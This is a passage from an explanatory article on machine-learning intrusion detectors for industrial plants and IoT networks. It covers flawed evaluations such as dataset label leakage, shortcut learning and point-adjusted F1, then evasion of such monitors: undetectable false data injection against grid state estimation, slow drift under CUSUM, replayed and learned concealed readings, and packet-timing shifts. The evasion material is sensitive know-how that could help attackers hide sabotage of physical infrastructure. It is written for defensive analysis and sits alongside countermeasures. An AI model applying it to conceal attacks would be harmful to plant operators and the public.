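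Each row of the dataset describes one packet, with a zero in any column that doesn't apply. A packet that doesn't use MQTT, a common messaging protocol for sensors, has a zero in the MQTT topic column, for example. The dataset's creators processed normal and attack traffic separately, and in the MQTT columns the zero came out as "0" for normal traffic and "0.0" for attacks. Researchers who follow the dataset's instructions treat seven columns as categories and create a yes-or-no feature for each distinct value, so "0" and "0.0" become different features. In four of the seven columns, no value occurs in both normal and attack rows, so a decision tree given just one of these four columns classified every test row correctly.

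Galal trained six common models on 15 splits of the data, first following the supplied instructions and then using a corrected procedure that writes every missing value the same way. The table gives the macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for normal traffic.

| Model | Supplied instructions | Corrected procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (trees that correct one another) | 1.0000 | 0.9503 |
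| Random forest | 1.0000 | 0.9343 |
| Decision tree | 1.0000 | 0.9271 |
| Small neural network | 0.99996 | 0.7858 |
| Logistic regression | 1.0000 | 0.7567 |
| Naive Bayes | 1.0000 | 0.6995 |

The perfect score for naive Bayes was the clearest warning. This method treats the features as independent of one another, which is too crude for a task that depends on combinations of features. Galal included it because a perfect score from such a weak model would mean that the data probably contains the answer. Two deep networks that Galal tested also reached 100% accuracy with the supplied instructions, and their macro-F1 fell by more than 0.21 after the correction.

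After the correction, Naive Bayes was 87.4% accurate. That is 2.8 percentage points better than labelling every row an attack, which would be 84.6% accurate because attacks make up 84.6% of the rows.

The mistake was easy to overlook because anyone who loads the columns as numbers sees identical zeros. Studies that left out the four columns avoided the problem, so Galal does not say that every published result on Edge-IIoTset is wrong. But other common ways of turning categories into numbers also preserve the two spellings, and papers rarely describe their data preparation in enough detail for an outsider to check. The corrected procedure also removed duplicate rows and replaced long text values with summaries, which may account for a little of the drop, though Galal considers the zeros the main cause.

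### A new device on the same network

Galal then rebuilt the dataset from the original recordings, with consistent zeros, and tested what happens when a farm adds a device that is new to the monitor. Each test left one device's normal traffic out of the training data. Galal measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of normal traffic correctly passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

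A random forest scored 0.9988 when Galal split the rows at random between training and testing. It did just as well when the soil moisture, water level or pH sensor was left out of training, and it scored 0.9118 without the temperature and humidity sensor. Without the Modbus device, it scored 0.5083. That score and a macro-F1 of 0.3098 imply that the random forest still caught nearly every attack but flagged about 98% of the normal Modbus traffic. A farm that tested this monitor on its sensors and then connected an irrigation controller would get an alarm for almost every message.

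The choice of model made a large difference. A small neural network scored 0.8164 on the Modbus device and had the best average over all five devices, although it did not stand out on a random split. Modbus was the only protocol for controlling equipment in the data, and Galal ran each of these tests once, so the result may reflect this device more than controllers in general.

### A different network

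In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) ran a harder test. They trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset and applied them unchanged to two other networks: Gotham 2025, an emulated smart city, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, an industrial control testbed. Because the three datasets describe traffic differently, the models could use only 16 features, which Hakim and colleagues derived from port numbers, protocols and four packet-header flags. These features did not include the four columns that revealed the labels.

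The table gives the F1 for attacks. The last column assumes that half of the Edge-IIoTset data are attacks, which follows from the published scores. The other two rows use the networks' natural attack shares, 10.6% and 7.3%.

| Network | Decision tree | Feed-forward network | Convolutional network | LSTM | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-IIoTset (home) | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.67 |
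| Gotham 2025 | 0.180 | 0.253 | 0.192 | 0.275 | 0.19 |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 0.134 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.14 |

On the industrial network, none of the models beat a program that flags everything. The decision tree nevertheless had a recall of 97.6% there, which looks excellent on its own. Its accuracy was 7.8%. Scaled to 10,000 records, these figures give the following counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
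|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 712 | 18 | 730 |
| Normal traffic | 9,202 | 68 | 9,270 |

The tree caught nearly all the attacks because it flagged nearly everything, including about 99% of the normal traffic. The three neural networks flagged 98% or 99% of the normal traffic too, and caught fewer attacks. Recall does not count these false alarms, and papers commonly report it without any measure that does. Lamberts and colleagues found this omission in at least a fifth of the papers in their review that gave recall.

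The port features explain much of the failure. A port number identifies the service a message is for. Researchers already knew that models memorise ports that happen to accompany attacks in one recording, so Hakim and colleagues replaced the exact numbers with four broad groups, including "no port". The models relied on the groups instead. The decision tree's most influential feature was a missing destination port, which occurred in 40.5% of the attack records on the training network but in less than 0.5% of those on either of the other networks.

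The industrial result is probably too pessimistic. The WUSTL data contains no packet flags, so Hakim and colleagues filled those four features with zeros. Each WUSTL record also summarises a whole connection instead of a single packet. An engineer installing a monitor would at least make sure it received the inputs it was trained on. Gotham is a fairer test because it had the same kind of records as the home network. The decision tree did no better than chance there, flagging about 57% of the attacks and 56% of the normal traffic.

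The attacks on Gotham are not especially hard to recognise. Alharbi and Ahmed (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning based Intrusion Detection in Realistic IoT Networks*, trained a random forest on Gotham itself, with more features, and reached an F1 of 0.99. Training on local data also helped some of the imported models. When Hakim and colleagues added 14,805 labelled records from Gotham, the decision tree's F1 rose from 0.170 to 0.638. The LSTM reached 0.585 with 2,961 records but fell to 0.429 with 14,805, and the convolutional network did not improve. Some of these labelled records must be attacks, and a new customer's network may not be able to supply them.

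### Learning the recording instead of the attack

Hakim and colleagues' port groups are an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that happens to accompany attacks in the training data but has little to do with them. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, found two obvious shortcuts in a set of 3.6 million traffic records from another laboratory. Apart from attacks that intercept traffic between other machines, 99.5% of the attack records came from a single computer. The laboratory had also recorded normal traffic and each kind of attack at separate times, so a model could tell them apart by date.

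To measure the effect, Roy and Minu trained models on some recordings and tested them on others. A gradient-boosting model had an average macro-F1 of 92.6% when it used only features of the traffic's behaviour, such as packet sizes and timing. Adding the date and time raised the average to 99.3%. These averages are weak evidence, because the first score varied by about eight percentage points across three splits of the recordings. The result is clearer for ARP spoofing, in which an intruder tricks devices on a local network into sending their traffic through the intruder's machine. The model's recall for this attack rose from 35.7% to 99.5% when the date and time were included, and both figures barely changed between splits. The extra 64 points would disappear on a real network, where an intruder can strike on any day.

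Some attacks were almost undetectable without such help. In DNS beaconing, an infected device contacts its controller at regular intervals through ordinary-looking requests for internet addresses. Three of the four models caught 27.8% of these requests when they had every feature except the time, and none when they had only behavioural features. Roy and Minu attribute the difference to the attacker's known address, though they removed port numbers and protocol details at the same stage. A single request looks normal, so a monitor would need to examine many together to detect the regular timing.

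By contrast, the three nonlinear models caught more than 99.8% of floods, network scans and database attacks from behaviour alone. High detection rates for such noisy attacks are therefore more believable than an average that also covers quiet ones.

The same doubt applies to the F1 of 0.99 on Gotham. Alharbi and Ahmed list a standardised timestamp among the fields they prepared. If the model received that field and the attacks took place at different times, part of the score may come from the timestamps.

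### Attacks missing from the training data

Classifiers that learn from recorded attacks on industrial systems are usually tested on a random fifth of the data, held out from training, so the test contains the same kinds of attack as the training data. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, instead removed one category of attack from training at a time. They tested three published detectors (a random forest, a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network) on a popular recording of 35 types of attack, in seven categories, on a miniature gas pipeline.

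The random forest's recall fell from 97.8% to 2.2% for commands that change settings such as the target pressure, and the neural network's recall fell from 90.3% to 6.3% for commands that change the state of the equipment. Precision hardly changed in any of the tests, so an operator who checked only whether the alarms were correct would not notice the drop in recall.

The detectors caught some attacks they had not been trained on. The random forest and the neural network recognised almost all messages with command codes that the plant never normally uses, but the support vector machine caught only 54.1%. Among false pressure readings, the detectors could recognise impossible values such as 6.9 × 10³¹ but mostly missed plausible ones such as 7.52. A simple list of allowed codes and values would also catch the easy cases. Kus and colleagues conclude that these detectors behave much more like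 signature-based systems than anomaly detectors.

Recording more attacks is not a practical remedy. *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) measured how many malicious packets such a classifier needs for training. On the same pipeline data, the random forest's recall was 98.7% after training on about 48,000 malicious packets, but only about 44% after training on 5,000. It learned to recognise an unused command code from three examples. For falsified sensor readings, its recall kept rising with every additional batch, which suggests that it was memorising individual cases.

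### Settings chosen with the answers in view

Even detectors that learn only from normal data need settings, such as thresholds and window lengths. Researchers can try many combinations on a recording that contains attacks and publish the best result. Plant operators who have no recorded attacks cannot choose settings this way.

Wolsing and colleagues measured how much detectors' performance depends on their settings by running them with up to 10,000 random combinations. TABOR, which learns timed sequences of states, reached an F1 of 0.79 on SWaT with the best combination, but its median was 0.15. MinMax, which only checks whether each reading stays within the range seen in training plus a margin, had a best score of 0.82 and a median of 0.80. On average, the ten best combinations from one plant's dataset did no better on another's than random combinations did.

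An engineer who understands TABOR would choose better settings than a program picking them at random, so 0.15 underestimates what a plant would get. Wolsing had also helped invent MinMax, which is a reason for others to repeat the comparison, and the published data and code make that possible. Still, a detector that works with almost any reasonable settings is much safer to install than one that needs an exact combination.

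MinMax's score may also depend heavily on one long attack in SWaT. A detector that flagged only this ten-hour attack, with no false alarms, would have a recall of 67% and an F1 of 0.80, although it would miss the other 35 attacks. Wolsing and colleagues suspect that some sudden drops in MinMax's score occurred when it stopped detecting this attack. Ordinary F1 weights each attack by its length, so it is a poor measure of how many intrusions an operator would notice.

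### Point adjustment

Many researchers have handled long attacks with point adjustment, which credits a detector with a whole attack if it flagged any moment of it. They reason that one alarm is enough to make a person look and find the rest, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains. But the method also counts the moments the detector missed as correct alarms.

Suppose a recording lasts 20 minutes, with an attack from minute 9 to minute 16. A detector that picks minutes at random flags minutes 3, 12 and 19.

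| | Flagged minutes | Correct | False | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 3, 12, 19 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 12.5% | 18% |
| After adjustment | 3, 9–16, 19 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 100% | 89% |

The adjustment turns one lucky guess into eight correct alarms, while each false alarm still counts once. The effect is stronger for longer attacks because random guesses are more likely to hit them. At one reading a second, a program that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one reading in a ten-minute attack. On a four-day recording with 15 hours of attacks, like SWaT's, its ordinary F1 would be about 2%, but its adjusted F1 would be about 97% if it hit every attack.

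Real datasets show the same effect. In 2022, Kim and other researchers found that random scores had a higher adjusted F1 than the leading detectors on most standard datasets, but the lowest ordinary F1, according to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024). An adjusted F1 of 90% is therefore weak evidence that a detector works well unless the paper also reports the adjusted F1 of random scores.

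Several replacements keep the idea that one alarm may be enough. Kim and colleagues proposed crediting the whole attack only if the detector flags at least a certain percentage of it. Another version requires the alarm to come soon after the attack begins. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends a composite F-score, which calculates recall over whole attacks and precision over individual moments. In the example, recall would be 100%, precision would stay at 33%, and F1 would be 50%. That score still overrates a random detector, but it does reflect the false alarms.

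Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested 11 replacement measures by scoring random detectors on six collections of data, mostly from outside industry. On the main collection of 250 recordings, a single random attempt rarely scored close to the best real detector. But researchers often run a method several times and report the best result. When Lyu kept the best of 41 random attempts, it reached at least 90% of the best real score on 98% of the recordings under affiliation F1, which gives credit for alarms close to an attack. The figure was 60% under the ordinary AUC and 8% under the area beneath the precision-recall curve. This last measure is harder to inflate because a random detector's precision stays near the share of readings that are attacks, which is tiny when attacks are rare. Lyu recommends using such measures and stating how many attempts a result came from.

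### Better tests

A test on a second network would expose many of these problems, but few researchers run one. Of the 609 publications that Lamberts and colleagues reviewed, 509 used a single dataset. When a publication combined public datasets, they usually came from the same laboratory.

A model trained on a water plant doesn't need to work at a gas pipeline if it will only monitor that water plant. But testing a method on one plant isn't enough to show that it suits industry in general, and a company that sells one trained model to many customers needs it to work at plants it wasn't trained on. Even a monitor that stays at one plant has to cope with change, such as the shift in SWaT's normal readings between the training and test recordings.

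For a single network, the most useful change is to split the data to match the conditions a monitor would face in a real installation. Training on earlier data and testing on later data shows whether the monitor still works after the data shifts. Leaving a device out of the training data, as Galal did, shows how the monitor handles a newly bought one. Roy and Minu ask researchers to keep all of each recording in either the training set or the test set. When they instead divided individual records at random, recall rose by up to 14 percentage points. Macro-F1 did not rise, because false alarms also increased, so a careless split doesn't always improve the main reported score. Researchers must also calculate averages and scaling factors from the training data only. Inoue and colleagues' support vector machine lost most of its F1 under that rule.

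F1 scores also depend on the share of attacks in the test data. Hakim and colleagues ran a second set of tests on samples they describe as balanced, and the decision tree's F1 on the industrial network rose from 0.134 to 0.530. The tree was no better at detection, since it still caught 97.6% of the attacks and flagged about 99% of the normal traffic. Its F1 rose because attacks now made up more of the sample, about 37% judging by the published scores. The Gotham sample, also described as balanced, contained only about 10% attacks, close to the natural share, and the scores there hardly changed. Hakim and colleagues conclude that balanced testing can reverse which network looks harder, but the unequal attack shares are enough to explain that reversal.

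Papers that report recall and the false-alarm rate separately avoid this confusion. An operator can put both into the precision formula, with a guess at how often attacks occur, to estimate what share of alarms would be real. Results for each kind of attack are just as important, because a detector can have a good average and still miss every stealthy attack.

Simple baselines take almost no effort to run. Comparing the imported models with a detector that flags everything would have shown how little they had learned, and naive Bayes exposed the fault in Edge-IIoTset. On process data, a range check like MinMax provides a baseline for judging more complicated detectors.

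### Results from operating plants

Few results from operating plants are public. According to Lamberts and colleagues, operators rarely give researchers data. Two-thirds of the publications in their review used no public dataset. Some of the private datasets may come from real facilities, but outsiders cannot check the results. Wolsing and colleagues write that plants have installed few of the detectors that researchers propose, and that trial installations have not matched the laboratory results, but they give no figures from a working plant. Blakely's sodium recordings came from a real facility, but the attacks in them were artificial.

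Secrecy is part of the reason, since a plant that publishes what its monitor misses also informs attackers. The rarity of attacks is another.

An operator could measure false alarms by running a monitor during several months of ordinary production, then publish the number of alarms and the hours staff spent on them without revealing how the plant works. To estimate recall, engineers could alter a copy of the live readings and feed it to the monitor without affecting any controller. The attacks would still be artificial, but the normal data would reflect the worn sensors, repairs and shift changes that a laboratory recording lacks.

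## Can an attacker hide from the monitor while it is running?

Artificial attacks are usually not designed to hide, but a real intruder may know that a monitor is running and try to evade it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* concludes from earlier evasion studies that a good score on unaltered data is no evidence that a detector can withstand such an intruder.

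### What the attacker knows and controls

A white-box attacker knows the detector's model, settings and threshold, and can test false readings on a private copy until some of them pass. A grey-box attacker knows some of these details, and a black-box attacker knows only roughly what kind of detector the plant uses. Against an online service, a black-box attacker can often submit thousands of variants and see which get through. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) point out in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* that this trial and error is risky in a plant because each failed attempt may raise an alarm.

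Access to the readings matters as much as knowledge. An intruder who controls the central SCADA system can read and change everything the monitor receives. One who has tapped the network and broken into a single pumping station may read everything but change only that station's readings. One who has only broken into the station can neither read nor change readings from elsewhere. The last two cases are realistic for water networks, where pumps and reservoirs may be kilometres apart and have separate controllers.

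False readings must agree with the genuine ones that the intruder can't change. If a pump appears to be off, the flow behind it should be zero and the tank it fills should stop rising. Erba and colleagues used a neural network to generate false readings and had to correct its output to satisfy such rules, for example by setting the speed of a stopped pump to zero. The intruder must also produce the readings before the next sample, which may be a second away. Network traffic is limited too, because a packet can't use two transport protocols at once and a command that the controller doesn't recognise has no effect.

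### False data that leaves the residual unchanged

An attacker who knows the physical equations a monitor checks can send false readings that satisfy them, so checking for physical consistency doesn't always help the defender. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) proved this for the check that grid operators use to find bad meter readings.

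A control centre cannot measure every quantity it needs, so it estimates the state of the grid from the available meters. In a simplified linear model,

z = Hx + e

Here z contains the m meter readings and x the n unknown quantities, such as the voltage angles at the grid's junctions. H is a table of numbers that depends on the layout and electrical properties of the lines, and e is measurement error. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best:

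x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W gives more weight to more accurate meters. The residual is z − Hx̂, and the centre suspects bad data if the residual's length exceeds a threshold. This test works well for detecting a broken meter, because its readings are usually inconsistent with those of the other meters.

Suppose an attacker adds a = Hc to the readings, where c is any list of n errors. The new estimate is

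(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The two Hc terms cancel, so the residual is the same as before the attack, however large c is. Lowering the threshold would only produce more false alarms.

A small example has two unknowns and three equally accurate meters, which measure x₁, x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

| | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Meter 3 | Estimated x₁ | Estimated x₂ | Length of residual |
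|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True readings | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| One false reading | 6 | 3 | 2 | 5.67 | 3.33 | 0.58 |
| Two coordinated false readings | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The single false reading contradicts the other two meters. The errors in the coordinated pair equal Hc with c = (1, 0), so the three readings agree with each other as well as the true ones would.

According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), an attacker who knows H and controls at least m − n + 1 meters can always find such an attack. That is two of the three meters in the example, and it would be more than 820 of the 1,122 meters in a test grid with 300 junctions. An attacker who can choose which meters to control needs far fewer. Liu and colleagues found that 10 were enough in most cases to put a specific error into one chosen quantity.

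The attacker still has to learn H, which is hard to obtain, and falsify several meters together. The proof also applies to a linear model, but real power flows are nonlinear. Even so, *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which false data biased a modern commercial-style estimator by more than 50% of the normal value without triggering its alarm.

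The reconstruction error in principal component analysis (PCA) has the same weakness, and Hotelling's T² makes up for it only when the false data is large.

### Which meters to protect

An attacker cannot change the reading of a protected meter, so its entry in a must be zero. Each protected meter gives an equation that c must satisfy. If the operator protects n meters whose rows in H are independent, meaning that none can be calculated from the others, the only solution is c = 0 and no hidden attack exists. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives a short proof. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) gives the intuition that the protected meters alone are enough to calculate the whole state, so the operator can use them to check the estimate from all the meters.

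Which meters the operator protects can matter more than how many. Bi and Zhang give an example with six meters and five junctions, one of which serves as the reference, leaving four unknown angles. Protecting the four meters on the lines blocks every hidden attack. If the operator instead protects every meter except the one on the line to the reference junction, the five protected meters measure only differences among the other four junctions. An attacker can then add the same error to all four angles by falsifying only the unprotected meter.

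Complete protection needs at least as many secured meters as there are unknowns, which can mean several hundred in a large grid. Bi and Zhang mention guards, video surveillance and tamper-proof communication as ways to secure meters, but they assume a fixed cost per meter and don't estimate it in money. Because securing them all may take a long time, they developed a method that protects the most important junctions first, using as few meters as possible. A fast approximate version solved a 300-junction case in seconds, while an exact calculation might take days. *Graph-Theoretic Framework* describes a cheaper option, which is to block only attacks that involve few meters, on the assumption that an intruder is unlikely to control many.

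### Slow deviation

An attacker who can't eliminate the residual can try to keep it small. In the tank example, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) ignored errors within an allowance b of 2 millimetres a minute, and its alarm threshold tau was 30 millimetres. An error of exactly 2 millimetres a minute therefore adds up to 12 centimetres in an hour without raising the sum.

The attacker can gain a little more by using up the threshold as well. The running total S is never smaller than the sum of all the residuals minus b for each minute. As long as there is no alarm, the residuals over T minutes therefore satisfy

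|r₁| + |r₂| + … + |r_T| ≤ tau + b × T

The largest error an attacker can hide after an hour is 30 + 2 × 60 = 150 millimetres. Over longer periods, tau hardly matters and the error can grow by b every minute, so this detector limits how fast hidden harm grows but not how large it gets.

Suppose the controller keeps the reported level at 600 millimetres and the tank overflows at 800. The attacker needs at least (200 − 30) / 2 = 85 minutes to make the tank overflow unnoticed. Halving b would double the time to 170 minutes, but ordinary noise would cause more false alarms.

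An independent check can limit the error. If a second gauge has its own cable to the control room and is accurate to 20 millimetres, any larger disagreement is suspicious, however slowly it developed. A float switch that closes the inlet at 750 millimetres would prevent the overflow even if nobody noticed the false reading. Manual checks also help if they are frequent enough. An engineer who reads a gauge on the tank every hour will find at most 150 millimetres of hidden error, but the attacker could hide almost three metres in a day, so the tank would overflow long before a daily inspection.

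### Replayed and imitated readings

An attacker can fool a learned detector with readings that resemble normal operation, even though the detector has no formula like H to solve. Erba and colleagues tested three ways to produce such readings. Replay repeats readings from the same time on an earlier day. The white-box method searches for values that lower the reconstruction error of the plant's detector. The learned method trains a separate autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to make abnormal readings plausible. For this method, the attacker needs to know only the general type of the plant's detector.

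The experiments used data from BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 readings every 15 minutes, and from 82 sensors in the WADI water testbed, each reporting every second. The detector was an autoencoder. The table shows its recall for moments when an attack was under way.

| Attacker's control of the readings | Method | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 60% | 68% |
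| All sensors | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All sensors | White-box | 14% | 7% |
| All sensors | Learned | 14% | 31% |
| One PLC's sensors | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| One PLC's sensors | White-box | 34% | 12% |
| One PLC's sensors, but can read all | Learned | 34% | 36% |
| One PLC's sensors, and can read only those | Learned | 39% | 45% |

Replay was the best method for an attacker who controlled all the sensors, and it required no calculation. It often failed when the attacker controlled only some, because the replayed readings contradicted the genuine ones. When Erba and colleagues chose sets of BATADAL sensors for replay, the detector caught more of the attack than it would have without concealment, unless the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 sensors. They describe replay as performing badly when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors.

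That figure does not hold in general, and which sensors the attacker controls evidently matters as much as how many. On WADI, replaying as few as three well-chosen sensors reduced recall. Even on BATADAL, replaying the sensors of one PLC cut recall from 60% to 36%.

The learned method worked with much less control and didn't need much data. With an autoencoder trained on only 16 hours of normal WADI readings, an attacker who could change every sensor reduced the detector's recall to 24%. On BATADAL, false readings designed without access to the plant's detector fooled autoencoder, LSTM and convolutional detectors, and the LSTM was the most vulnerable. A plant that runs all three should therefore not count them as independent checks.

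Erba and colleagues also tried their methods on the live WADI plant. The detector caught four of five physical manipulations when they were not concealed and none when they were. The program needed about 5 milliseconds to generate each set of learned readings, fast enough for a plant that reported every ten seconds. However, the researchers gave the attacker control of all the sensors and changed the values in software, without an actual break-in.

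Zizzo and others needed even fewer sensors at SWaT. With white-box access, they hid real attacks from an LSTM detector by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026).

### Authenticated sensors and physical watermarks

Authenticating every sensor's messages would stop an intruder on the network from falsifying them, as Erba and colleagues note, but it would make normal operation more expensive. It also wouldn't help if the intruder controlled the computer that signs the messages. A few separately wired sensors are a cheaper compromise for an old plant. They have to measure something the attacker needs to falsify, but there is no simple rule for choosing them when the monitor is a neural network, as there is for power grids. An engineer could start with the quantities that can cause damage, such as tank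 level or boiler pressure.

Physical watermarking is a defence against replay. The control system adds small random changes to its commands and checks whether the readings respond. Replayed readings contain the response to earlier changes, so they don't match the current ones. Erba and colleagues assume that the control centre does no such probing, so their results don't apply to a plant with a watermark.

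Suppose that each minute the tank's controller randomly raises or lowers the inflow by 0.3 cubic metres an hour, which changes the level by 3.3 millimetres. The detector predicts the level from the secret commands instead of the reported flow. During a replay, the recorded changes differ from the current ones in about half of the minutes, each time causing a residual of 6.7 millimetres. With the earlier settings and no other noise, CUSUM would raise an alarm after roughly 20 minutes on average. The drawback is that the level is never quite steady and the valve moves every minute, which wears it out sooner. A smaller watermark causes less wear but takes longer to expose a replay. The defence fails against an intruder who can read the commands and calculate the correct response.

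### Changing what a traffic monitor sees

Researchers often test monitors of network traffic by changing the model's inputs directly and counting how many of its decisions become wrong. Hakim and colleagues, whose small models failed on other networks, also ran this kind of test on the network the models were trained on. They took 100 records and used a method that queries a model repeatedly, searching for a small change to the record that reverses the model's decision.

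All four models had classified 94% or 95% of the records correctly. Accuracy fell by 44 to 45 percentage points for the decision tree and the convolutional network, to about 50%, and by 88 points for the feed-forward network and the LSTM, to 6%. With 100 records, an accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the gap between the two pairs. But Hakim and colleagues ran the test only once for each model.

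It is much less clear whether an attacker could send such traffic. Each record consists of 16 yes-or-no indicators: four for packet flags, four for the source port group, four for the destination port group and four for the protocol. A real packet belongs to exactly one group in each of the last three sets, and only TCP packets carry the flags, so at most 304 combinations are possible. The search method can produce fractional values or a packet that is partly TCP and partly UDP, and Hakim and colleagues describe no check that would reject these. Even a valid combination is useless to an attacker if the packet no longer carries out the attack. For example, a flood of connection requests has to use TCP and set the flag that requests a connection.

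The test also included normal records, and turning one of those into a false alarm doesn't hide an attack. So the losses in accuracy show that the models are fragile, but are a poor estimate of how often an intruder could evade them. With only 304 possible inputs, a defender could run all of them through the model and see which ones it accepts.

Ennaji and colleagues measured how often altered inputs contradict basic arithmetic. For example, five packets with an average gap of 0.2 seconds must span 0.8 seconds. When attacks did not preserve such relationships, about 44% to 67% of the altered records were impossible. The check also wrongly rejected some records that the researchers had calculated from packets with valid times.

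### Hiding in the timing

Ennaji and colleagues then tested an attack that changes only the timing of packets sent from the attacker's machine. Many traffic monitors divide time into windows, two seconds long in this study, and calculate features such as the number of packets in each. Sending a packet slightly earlier or later can move it into a neighbouring window and change the features of both windows. The attacker doesn't need to query the monitor or record any normal traffic.

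The tests covered three models and 14 kinds of attack from two datasets. With shifts of up to a second, the share of previously flagged windows that no longer raised an alarm ranged from almost zero to 96%.

| Dataset and attack | Two tree-based models | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT: distributed denial of service | 0% | 0.01% |
| ToN-IoT: network scanning | 0.1–0.2% | 1.1% |
| ToN-IoT: ransomware | 6% | 41% |
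| DataSense: distributed denial of service | 85–87% | 96% |

The two denial-of-service results differ because the DataSense attack ties up a server with slow, sparse connections, while a flood fills every window with packets. Moving a few packets out of a sparse window can empty it. The monitor then has no record to classify, and the study counts this as a success for the attacker. A monitor that also tracks connections over longer periods might still detect the attack.

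A check that compares packet times with the expected schedule detects large shifts more easily than small ones. It missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds, but only 34% when they could reach one second. Monitors that compared a connection's timing only with its own usual variation missed more than 91% at every limit, because the attack is designed to stay within that variation. Ennaji and colleagues tested one kind of attack and give no false-alarm rate for the schedule check, so it is unclear how much extra work it would create for an operator.

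An attacker who can repeatedly query the monitor does better but leaves more evidence. The comparison attack in the same study used between 10 and 328,870 queries for each category, and a system that logs queries would notice most of those totals. Another method, TANTRA, needs no queries but requires a recording of the victim's normal traffic. It changes the timing of attack packets to match that traffic. According to Ennaji and colleagues, TANTRA's inventors reported that an average of 99.99% of the altered traffic evaded three detectors, including the one inside Kitsune. The inventors proposed retraining the detectors on such traffic as a defence. Their result doesn't show that the attacks kept their full force, since slowing a flood to the pace of ordinary traffic weakens it.

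### Training the monitor against an attacker

Adversarial training adds evasive attacks to the training data. Erba and colleagues argue that it doesn't suit their detectors, which learn only from normal readings and so have no attack class to add these examples to. A classifier that already learns from recorded attacks can use adversarial training.

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, measured the benefit on a laboratory rig that mixes liquids under the control of a Siemens PLC. Their attacker delays messages between the PLC and the equipment, and uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to do damage without raising an alarm. The researchers trained it in simulation, then tested it on the rig against five neural networks. On average, a cautious version of the attacker shifted the process 3% from its set points and a bold version 9%, so staying hidden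 again meant doing less harm. In validation runs, the cautious attacker also reduced output by about 4% and made the actuators work 8% more often, which would wear them out sooner.

The networks caught 84% to 99% of random delays. The next table shows their recall for the cautious attacker, before and after adversarial training.

| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
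| Black-box | 69–70% | 68–71% |
| Grey-box | 28–37% | 43–50% |
| White-box | 0.1% or less | 5–7% |

Only about 51% of the alarms in the black-box case were real, although the recall looks acceptable. If attacks made up half of the test data, the networks must also have flagged about 68% of the normal data, which is little better than guessing. Adversarial training raised black-box precision to about 60%. It helped most against the grey-box attacker, but the networks still missed almost all of the white-box attacks. A plant therefore has good reason to keep the details of its detector secret, although it shouldn't depend on secrecy alone.

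Pasikhani and colleagues also combined several defences and measured recall across the different kinds of attack. An average of three different networks caught 33% of attacks. Adjusting the thresholds to recent conditions raised this to 37%, and filtering noise from the inputs raised it to 39%. Adversarial training brought it to 49% when the training opponent had a fixed strategy and 45% when the opponent kept adapting. The best combination, which included a detector trained by reinforcement learning, reached 52%. The comparison does not include false-alarm rates, so some of the improvement may have come from raising more alarms overall.

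These results need some caution because one published grey-box recall for the bold attacker contradicts the F1 score beside it, and all the detectors were neural networks. Pasikhani and colleagues excluded detectors based on physical rules from the study, but suggest adding such rules to the PLC, for example a limit on how long the process may take to respond to a command. A delayed message would break that rule. False readings carried over easily between networks in Erba's tests, so a simple rule or a separately wired sensor would probably add more protection than a fourth network.

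### Evidence from real attacks

No publicly documented incident shows an attacker evading a learned monitor in a working plant. Stuxnet comes closest in method because it replayed normal readings, but there is no public evidence that Natanz had a learned monitor. The false measurements in Lviv misled an ordinary heating system. The attackers in the 2026 Siemens advisory disguised their tools as monitoring software, but the agencies did not report that this defeated a learned monitor.

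The lack of cases is weak evidence that such monitors are hard to evade. Few plants have installed them, and many intruders can still reach a controller that has a default password and no monitor. A successful evasion would also leave no alarm to investigate. If the attack caused only slow wear, the operator might replace a worn pump and never look for an intruder.

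## What happens if the data the monitor learns from is corrupted?

If nobody notices an intruder, the plant stores the readings from the attack with its ordinary ones, and the next version of the monitor may learn from them. An anomaly detector that trains only on "normal" data has no examples of attacks for comparison, so it treats everything in its training set as normal. A recording that includes an overflowing tank can therefore teach it to accept overflows.

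### How bad data gets in

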